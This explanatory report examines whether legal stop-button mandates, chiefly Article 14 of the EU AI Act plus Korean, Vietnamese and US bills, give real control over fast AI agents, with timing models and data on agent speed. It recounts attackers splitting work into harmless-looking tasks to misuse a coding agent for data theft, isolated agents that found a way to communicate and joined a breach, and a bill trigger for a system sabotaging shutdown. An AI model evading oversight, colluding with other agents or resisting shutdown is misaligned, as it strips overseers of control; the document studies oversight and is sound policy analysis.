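# Do stop-button requirements give people real control over fast AI systems?

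## What do the laws that require a stop button say?

A stop-button requirement, or stop mandate, is a legal duty to ensure that a person can halt an AI system while it runs. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the general AI law that the European Union adopted in June 2024. South Korea and Vietnam have related laws, and American legislators have proposed several since 2024. The idea comes from the emergency stop buttons on machinery such as escalators and production lines.

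People disagree about whether the idea carries over to software. Critics argue that a fast system will do its harm before anyone can notice the problem, decide to act and press the button, so the button gives only nominal control. Defenders reply that even a late stop limits the damage, and that a legal right to stop a system is useful for reasons that have little to do with pressing the button. The legal texts are short and cover less than either side suggests.

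### AI agents and two ways of supervising them

The dispute is mostly about AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they carry out actions over many steps instead of only producing text. The taxonomy in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes an agent for accounts departments. It extracts the figures from an invoice, checks them against the purchase order, routes the invoice for approval and triggers the payment.

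A firm can supervise such an agent in two ways. It can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it, which engineers often call having a human "in the loop". Or it can let the agent act while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong, which they often call having a human "on the loop". If the person does nothing, the agent waits under the first arrangement but keeps acting under the second, so it could go on sending payments while the clerk who watches them is at lunch.

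A stop button belongs to the second arrangement, and its value depends on the watcher's chance of using it in time. Many deployments fall between the two arrangements. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete long tasks alone.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which are AI systems with uses that the Act subjects to its strictest duties short of a ban. The Act divides responsibility for these systems between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The deployer assigns a person, the overseer, to watch the system and override or stop it if necessary.

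Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. On the face of it, a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, and the same stop button would not be adequate for every system.

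Article 14(4) turns the general duty into five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a form that the overseer is able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong;
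- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (e) contains the stop requirement. It allows "a similar procedure" in place of a physical button, so a command in an admin console presumably counts. It sets no deadline for the halt to take effect after a fault, so it is unclear whether a button that no one can press in time would comply. The law professor Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act also does not define a safe state. For an agent with half its work done, it is far from obvious what a safe state would be.

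The Act requires human approval in advance in only one case. Under Article 14(5), a deployer that uses AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. For every other high-risk use, the Act requires only that a person be able to watch the system and interrupt it.

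### Who owes what

The provider must build the stop. Perez identifies two supporting duties that the provider must meet before the system is used. It must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs in the technical documentation, and it must describe those measures to the deployer in the instructions for use. After that, the deployer has most of the responsibility. Under Article 26(2), it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them support.

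Article 26(5) adds a second kind of stop. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay". The organisation makes this decision, and can do so hours or days after the first sign of trouble, whereas the overseer's button under Article 14(4)(e) is for use as the trouble happens. Perez objects that the deployer judges for itself whether the threshold for suspension has been crossed, and so can put off an expensive interruption by finding the evidence insufficient.

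Perez states that the Act leaves halting a running system to the overseer and the deployer, and gives no public official the power to use the stop button in Article 14(4)(e). A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, can require an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. But the operator may have up to fifteen working days to comply. A provider must report a serious incident within fifteen days, within ten if someone has died, and within two in the most serious categories. According to Perez, the Act sets the order in which the parties must tell one another about a problem, but not the order in which they must act. The Act also does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

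The firm that sells an AI agent is often different from the firm that trained the model inside it. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model provider has its own duties, while Article 14 binds the provider of the finished system. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the new provider can show compliance. Perez worries that the duty to act may fall on the party less able to stop the system.

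### When an AI agent falls under the duty

The Act regulates AI systems and never defines "agent", but Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, so whether it applies to an agent depends on what the agent is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and policing. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, that already need outside safety checks under EU law.

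An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is therefore high-risk, and so is one that assesses people's creditworthiness. A customer-service agent that issues refunds is normally not high-risk, but it can become so if the firm connects it to credit or insurance decisions. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software has transparency duties and perhaps duties under the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, but Nannini and colleagues do not list it as high-risk. Coding agents have some of the widest technical reach of any agents, yet in ordinary use they fall outside the world's best-known stop-button requirement.

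Those it covers do not have to comply yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

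The technical standards meant to turn Article 14 into specifications were also unfinished. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the standard on human oversight was still a confidential working draft, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, had issued no guidance on agents. So there is not yet an official account of what a stop button on an agent should look like.

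### How rare such laws are

Perez surveyed forty instruments (laws, international texts, technical standards and company policies) to find out how many require a stop at all. The core purpose of each is to govern AI systems or services. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a kind of output, such as deepfakes. Perez counted a provision if it let someone order an interruption of a system or service, or required someone to carry one out or make one possible.

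Seven of the forty legally require a stop in this sense. The share is small partly because of what the list includes. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, all aimed at much the same problem, and about ten more are company policies, voluntary codes and standards, which are not legally binding whatever they contain. Perez also acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete.

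Only three of the seven provisions cover stopping a system while it runs: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law of 2025 and an older Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four act on a service or on someone's right to use it. Two sets of Chinese rules let regulators suspend a service. The rules also require providers to cut off illegal content or, on discovering a major security threat, to limit or stop the service. A California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

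Korea's older law provides for an "emergency shutdown", as its official translation calls it. Under Article 60, the Minister of Science and ICT may publish details of how the shutdown should work and recommend that developers and service providers adopt it. The head of any central government agency may also request that a developer, provider or user activate the shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Oddly, the article does not require anyone to build the shutdown function that a company may have to use. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body behind it. The AI law of 2026 refers to the emergency shutdown only to fund research into how to implement it.

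Vietnam's law has been in force since 1 March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national instrument in the survey. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension "when necessary", so Vietnam, unlike the EU, gives officials direct power over a running system. But the duties in Article 12 begin only after a serious incident, and of the three laws only the EU's requires a stop to be designed in beforehand.

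### The American proposals

No AI law in force in the United States provides for halting a running system. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but these laws give no one the power to interrupt a system. When the federal government forced two commercial Anthropic models offline in June 2026, it had to rely on trade law. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

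California nearly adopted a stop requirement two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

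The most detailed pending proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The bill would cover a system if the computing power behind it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company that offers it to outside users earns at least $500 million a year from it.

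According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, restrict users' access, reduce a system's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so a full shutdown would not normally come first, which makes "kill switch" a slightly misleading name. The government could not carry out the measures itself. The company would do so, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied.

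Perez calls this bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation. However, the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents, during an internal test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

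As of 26 November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. If the bill doesn't get one by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The Senate's version, the AI Emergency Button Act, is simpler. Proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reported that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed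 a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy refused. The bill can still take the ordinary route through committee.

Two days later, on 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide for California. The Indian Express (2026) reported that the options the panel must consider include a kill switch for advanced systems, the idea he had vetoed. The order itself does not require anyone to build or use one.

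The EU selects systems by their use, while the American bill H.R. 9917 selects them by cost and revenue. A recruitment agent from a small software firm falls under Article 14 but would fall far below the American thresholds. A leading company's model used to write code could exceed those thresholds and still fall outside Article 14.

The laws and bills also differ on who controls the stop button. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT presses it when a vendor's agent runs inside the customer's business software. Article 14 gives the button to the customer's overseer, who can see what the agent is doing to the business but may know little about the model. Both American bills leave it with the developer, who knows the model but may not know what a particular customer's agent is doing at that moment.

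## What exactly does the argument claim?

Whoever holds the stop button needs time to use it, and critics of stop mandates argue that with some AI systems nobody has enough. That observation about speed is only the start of their argument. In full, it has five steps:

1. For some AI systems, the time to harm is shorter than the time to stop.
2. In those cases a stop cannot prevent the harm.
3. The law, or the people who apply it, still count the stop as human oversight.
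4. This makes the system acceptable to those who approve, buy or live with it, and puts the blame on the overseer when it fails.
5. So the mandate gives only nominal control, and may do more harm than good.

Step 1 is empirical, and it may be true of a payments agent but false of an agent that drafts contracts. Step 2 follows from the definitions of the two times, so it needs no evidence of its own. Step 3 combines a legal claim about what satisfies rules such as Article 14 with an empirical claim about what regulators and auditors accept in practice. Step 4 is mostly an empirical claim about whether a stop button makes people more willing to approve a risky system, but it also raises the moral question of whether it is fair to blame an overseer who had no real chance to intervene. Step 5 is also partly moral, because it requires weighing the harm that the mandate prevents against the harm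 that it encourages.

Engineers can measure how fast an agent acts and how long people take to react, but those measurements are relevant only to the first two steps of the argument. Someone could accept both steps and still think the mandate is worth having.

### The timing test

The time to harm runs from the system's first wrong action to the point at which its effect can no longer be undone. The time to stop starts at the same moment and runs until a halt takes effect:

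time to stop = noticing + deciding + pressing + halting

A stop prevents a harm only if:

time to stop < time to harm

It is easy to forget that halting takes time, since pressing a button sends an instruction that the agent may take a while to obey. The test is worded "only if" because a halt that comes in time can still fail or cause damage of its own.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach a similar test by asking what the human supervisor can cause or prevent. Their test is whether the person can intervene before a particular output takes effect, however much time has passed. For example, a clerk who reviews the day's decisions at five o'clock is in time if the firm holds them until she has finished, but if they went out at noon, her review can only improve the next day's decisions.

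Baum and Laux also give the example of a self-driving car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change but brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver controls the lane change, but the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so they deny that the driver is meaningfully supervising it in real time. Calling a whole system "too fast to stop" is therefore imprecise, because one system can pass the test for some decisions and fail it for others.

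### A worked example

Suppose an agent in an accounts department develops a fault and starts sending a wrong payment of €1,000 every 2 seconds. Each payment becomes final 10 seconds after the agent sends it. A clerk notices, decides to act and presses the stop button, and the halt takes effect 90 seconds after the first wrong payment.

By then the agent has sent 90 ÷ 2 = 45 payments. The final ones are those that it sent more than 10 seconds before the halt, which makes (90 − 10) ÷ 2 = 40. (This counts anything due to happen at exactly second 90 as stopped in time.)

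| Payments | When the agent sends them | State when the halt takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | seconds 0 to 78 | final |
| 41 to 45 | seconds 80 to 88 | sent, but not yet final |
| 46 onwards | second 90 onwards | never sent |

So €40,000 is gone. If the halt only stops the agent from sending new payments, the five pending ones will also go through, bringing the loss to €45,000, unless someone cancels them by hand within seconds. A halt that also cancels pending payments would save that €5,000.

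For the first payment, the time to harm is 10 seconds and the time to stop is 90, so the stop fails the test. It passes for every payment the agent had not yet sent, which is why defenders say even a late stop saves money.

Suppose that noticing the problem took 60 of the 90 seconds, deciding took 20, and pressing the button and halting the system took 10. A button that took no time to press and worked at once would bring the halt forward to second 80, and 35 payments would still be final. Nearly all the delay comes from the person, and the words "stop button" in Article 14(4)(e) don't shorten that part. The monitoring ability in Article 14(4)(a) does address noticing, but the Act sets no time limit for it.

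### Wiener and Bainbridge

The first two steps of the argument are more than sixty years old. They appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He pointed out that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, which makes human criticism too late to matter. His simplest example was a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

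Wiener was mainly concerned with whether people would notice that they needed to intervene. He argued that the power to change a machine's course isn't enough, because a person may lack the information to know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but the patient can't stand up because they get no feedback about their body's position. With a machine that takes in data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

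One of his examples plays out over months. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output. Although the factory has an off switch, the owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example fits the timing test well because the test compares two durations, which can be seconds or months long.

Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can usefully interfere, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want; he did not call for a better switch.

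In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied this problem among operators in automated process plants, and also drew examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, but they then ask the operator to check that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't check the decisions in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

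Bainbridge added that automation can hide a growing fault, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. For example, a control system that compensates for a leak holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. By the time the operator sees a trend, the process may be out of control. The operator therefore notices the fault later and has less time to respond.

Her advice depended on how much time the operator has. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If there is somewhat less time, an operator who has repeatedly practised a response on a realistic simulator may be able to hold the process steady for a while. For failures that unfold within seconds, such as those in a pressurised water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one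 and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

Neither author was writing about a legal duty to provide a stop, so neither made the full five-step argument. Bainbridge came close to step 4 when she remarked in passing that the public won't accept high-risk systems with no human component, which suggests that a firm may keep a person at the controls partly to reassure people. On the technical problem, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

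### The legal papers of 2026

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object to Article 14 in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) presuppose that an overseer can understand the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They call these assumptions naive for agents, which can work faster than any person and may interact with other agents or their own subagents.

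They also argue that a kill switch needs someone to specify in advance the events that will trigger it, which is hard when an agent acts alone in situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback, they add, returns a system to an earlier safe state, and there may be none after an agent does something irreversible.

The point about kill switches applies to automatic trips, which act quickly but catch only what their designers expected. A person with a button doesn't need a list of triggering events and can press it because something looks odd. That is a good reason to have a person there, but people need time to notice a problem and react, so a fault that is both fast and unforeseen may get past both the person and the automatic trip.

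Speed doesn't explain every failure either. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over about a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. The losses built up slowly enough for a person to step in on any working day, but as with Wiener's bottle factory, it was hard to see that someone should.

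On step 3, the legal one, Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act does not clearly require the deployer to put the provider's more complex oversight measures into practice.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present, and that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. Requiring ability partly helps defenders of the Act, since a button that nobody can press in time is hard to describe as an ability to intervene. But a regulator can check that a button exists far more easily than whether anyone could press it in time, so step 3 may describe how officials apply the Act better than it describes the Act's wording.

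In a later paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), including Laux, argue that reactive oversight, their term for watching and stepping in, has structural limits with agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every message, she might as well not have the agent, but if she reviews its work only in bulk, she will miss harms that become visible only after they have built up.

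One such harm is a pattern of declined meetings that quietly cuts a student off from supervision. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself. The timing test is hard to apply here because it starts both clocks at the first wrong action, and it is hard to say that any single action was wrong. The agent is also not especially fast, and slowing it down wouldn't help much. Baum and colleagues have therefore found a weakness in watching and stopping that the five-step argument, which emphasizes speed, leaves out. Like Wiener, they want people to do more of the work before the machine starts. The person sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back, then revises them after inspecting what the agent did.

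### Worse than nothing, or just not enough?

The weak version of the conclusion is that a stop-button requirement is not enough on its own, and the strong version is that it is worse than having no requirement.

Most recent authors hold the weak version. Baum and colleagues say that oversight in advance must complement reactive oversight, and consider their approach compatible with Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act ill-suited to agents and want policymakers to change course. They object that it gives too little control, which is no reason to repeal the stop requirement. Perez warns that a stop command that arrives seconds late may come after the harm, and describes the human overseer as the weakest link, but wants more requirements for stopping agents and several places from which to stop each one. A practitioner writing on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, used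 to advise clients to keep a human in the loop and a kill switch. He now considers that impossible for the most complex and consequential agents, and wants other machines to monitor them and report to people.

Some experts accept the difficulty and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that agents' actions may be irreversible and that their errors compound, but it keeps interruptibility as a principle. It recommends shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning, and a named party responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions.

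The strong version has fewer outright defenders. Ben Green probably comes closest. He studied forty-one policies on human oversight and, according to Perez's summary, concluded that they lend legitimacy to algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. But he was studying human oversight of government algorithms in general, and a stop button is only one part of that.

To show that a mandate is worse than nothing, a critic has to say what would have happened without it. If the firm would have run the payments agent anyway, the button costs little and might save some money. If the regulator would otherwise have refused the agent, or insisted on a longer delay before payments became final, the button has replaced a better protection. Evidence about timing can't show which is true, so the strong version depends almost entirely on step 4.

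Some of the harshest conclusions are not part of either version. Bainbridge says engineers should not build a process that fails too fast for any reliable response if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Baum and colleagues say firms should defer high-risk agents that they cannot effectively oversee. Both object to the system itself, and their objections would apply whether or not the law required a button.

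## How fast do current AI agents act?

Step 1 of the argument is that some systems do irreversible harm before anyone can stop them. People often defend this by saying that agents work at "machine speed", but the term is vague. For example, according to Help Net Security's *Proofpoint addresses AI threats with intent-based security* (2026), one request to an AI can set off dozens of actions across several systems, "often at machine speed and without human oversight". The article, which describes a product that the security firm Proofpoint sells for supervising agents, gives no figure in seconds.

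The phrase covers at least four different quantities:

- seconds per action, the gap between one of an agent's actions and the next;
- actions per task, which affects how long the agent runs before it stops by itself;
- the number of agents running in parallel;
- the time to harm.

Only the time to harm enters the timing test. The other three determine how much damage builds up before a halt. Suppose A agents develop the same fault at the same moment, and each takes a wrong action every s seconds. If an action becomes final after H seconds and the halt takes effect after T seconds, then, roughly:

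wrong actions already final at the halt = A × (T − H) ÷ s

For the faulty payments agent in the worked example, this gives 1 × (90 − 10) ÷ 2 = 40 final payments. Twenty copies with the same fault would make 800, while a single agent ten times slower would make only four. However slowly the agent sends later payments, the first still becomes final after 10 seconds. If the agent had only thirty invoices to pay, it would send the last one at second 58 and finish before the clerk pressed the button.

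### Seconds per action

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on the agents that do research and engineering inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month as part of its monitoring. That averages roughly 370 decisions a second, or one per agent every 80 seconds.

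An average gap of 80 seconds is much longer than "machine speed" suggests, but it is a rough estimate that assumes both figures cover the same agents. If the billion decisions came from a larger group, the true average is longer. An agent may also act in bursts, taking five actions in ten seconds and then waiting half an hour for an experiment to finish, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly it could take two harmful actions in a row.

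The best-known figure for the speed of AI agents comes from a hacking operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, tricked its coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking about thirty organisations. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that peak activity included thousands of requests, at sustained rates of "multiple operations per second". Some later reports changed this to thousands of requests per second, a far stronger claim.

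Even the correct figure covers the whole operation, and Anthropic does not break it down by agent. GTG-1002 ran groups of Claude agents against several targets at once. Ten agents that each act every four seconds would together produce 2.5 actions a second, though no single agent would be especially fast.

Speed also depends on settings that the developer or the customer chooses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a "Fast Mode" in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times faster than usual. Any figure for seconds per action therefore depends partly on the speed someone chose to pay for.

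### How long agents run between human turns

The same study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, a period Anthropic calls a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users gave the agent different work.

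Half of all turns therefore end before the clerk in the worked example would have pressed the stop button. The agent then waits for its user, who can check the work before asking for more, so a short turn limits damage even without a button, provided that none of its actions were irreversible. A forty-minute turn leaves plenty of time to press the button, but only if someone keeps watching until the end.

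By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, but many turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. The most experienced users are therefore the most likely to rely on watching the agent and stopping it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how difficult a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Its estimate was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least sixteen for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are often confused with running time, but they don't measure how long the model itself takes. If a model finishes a five-hour task in twenty minutes, an overseer has only those twenty minutes to stop it.

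The number of actions an agent takes per task is harder to establish than its running time. Proofpoint's figure of "dozens" is plausible, since an agent making one decision every 80 seconds would make about 34 in a 45-minute turn. But that calculation combines data from Anthropic's internal agents and its customers' coding sessions, so it is only a check on the order of magnitude.

Some tasks take far longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results in a common forum. They used a total of 800 hours of agent time. If all nine ran throughout, the project lasted about 89 hours, or nearly four days. A supervisor who checked every morning could have stopped it before most of the work was done.

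### Many slow agents make a fast system

The highest rates come from running many agents at once. A person can follow one agent that makes a decision every 80 seconds. Twenty such agents make a decision every four seconds, and Anthropic's 30,000 make several hundred every second. Few accounts departments will run close to 30,000 agents, but one clerk cannot read everything that even a few dozen do.

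Anthropic doesn't ask people to read every agent transcript. According to Mint, every action passes through an automatic monitor before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August the monitor made about a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. That is about 21,000 blocks, or one every two minutes. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have done any harm. A second system examines actions afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about fifty of those reach a person.

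Agents that run in parallel can also share a fault, because they may be copies of one model with the same instructions or may pass the fault to one another. Perez reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part. This raises A in the formula above, which multiplies the damage even if no single agent speeds up.

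An overseer of hundreds of agents also has more to decide than whether to press the button, which is the only choice with a single agent. They must first work out which agents have gone wrong, or stop them all and lose the work of those that were behaving properly.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Time to harm matters most to the argument, but there is less evidence about it than about the other three. The closest evidence is Anthropic's analysis of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a connected tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. In the analysis, 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

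These figures are evidence against the claim that agents in general cause instant, irreversible harm. Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in them. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and review work before releasing it. The sample covers only one company's models, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests.

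The analysis also considered each call separately. For example, an agent can read a confidential file and then post a summary of it on a public page. A classifier might reasonably mark both steps as reversible, because reading the file changes nothing and the firm can delete the page, but the leak is permanent once a stranger has read the page.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the total can be large. Nobody has shown that this share holds for Anthropic's internal agents, but if it did, a single agent would take an irreversible action about once every three hours, and all 30,000 together would take about three a second. Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a correct email to a customer.

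The study counts how often an action can't be undone, but it doesn't measure how long people have to undo the rest. That time usually depends on something outside the agent. A bank's rules determine when a payment becomes final. An email is final once the recipient reads it, or a few seconds after sending if the mail program allows a recall. A faulty software update may do little damage if engineers can restore the previous version in a minute.

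How soon a deletion causes permanent harm depends on backups and permissions as well as the agent's speed. Suppose a firm backs up its customer database at 2 a.m., and an agent deletes the live copy at 3 p.m. The command takes about a second, and no stop button could save the thirteen hours of records added since the backup. The older records can be recovered for as long as the backup survives. But if the agent's credentials also let it delete backups, one more command can make the whole loss permanent. The agent is equally fast in both cases, but access to the backups can cut the time to harm for the older records from weeks to a few seconds.

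### A data theft, step by step

The GTG-1002 report includes a timeline of an agent doing real damage. It describes an example operation against a database, which took Claude between two and six hours:

1. It logged in with stolen credentials.
2. It mapped the database and queried the tables of user accounts.
3. It extracted account details and password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords.
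4. It identified the accounts with the most privileges.
5. It created a hidden account for getting back in later.
6. It downloaded the results.
7. It searched them for valuable intelligence, sorted them and wrote a summary.

In one hacking campaign, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in through it, and a person spent two to ten minutes on that phase. In a later phase, a human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving which data to take. According to Anthropic's public summary of the campaign, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions for each target.

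An operation that sent several requests a second still needed hours to steal data from a database. Someone watching from the first login could have stopped it before the download. The victim could delete the hidden account after finding it but couldn't undo the theft of the data. Anthropic doesn't give times for the separate steps, and the download came before the end, so a defender would have had at most two to six hours.

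No defender was watching from the first login. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent and banning accounts as it identified them. The agents' users were the attackers, who had no wish to press stop. The harm was slow, but it got past its overseers because the attackers had split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, which made it hard to recognise.

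### The 27-second heist

Proofpoint's chief executive, Sumit Dhawan, gave a much shorter time. At a company event in London in 2026, he described a recent "cyber heist" that took 27 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Every organization has to invest in getting this right*. The article doesn't include the victim's name, a source for the figure, or an explanation of what the 27 seconds cover. They might run from the first break-in to the theft, or cover only the final transfer after weeks of preparation.

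Proofpoint, which sells protection against such attacks, made this claim at its own event. The claim may be true, but it is poor evidence about how long an overseer has to stop an agent under Article 14. The example concerns criminals attacking a company, and TechRadar's account doesn't show that an AI agent carried out the attack or that a firm's own agent malfunctioned.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, says that the time between finding a military target and striking it has shrunk from hours to minutes or even seconds, and questions how much real-time control people can have at that speed. The column gives no measurements for this, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems. The column also points out that when software proposes many more targets, people have less time to consider each one,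 even if they make every final decision.

### Slower systems under the Act

Many of the systems that Article 14 does cover are slower than any of these. Software that ranks job applicants may score a thousand CVs in a minute, but the ranking has little effect until someone arranges interviews, and the employer can usually correct a mistake until it fills the post. A credit assessment often feeds into a decision that takes days. Both systems act quickly, but the harm takes longer to occur, so a person who noticed a fault would have time to halt the system and reverse its results.

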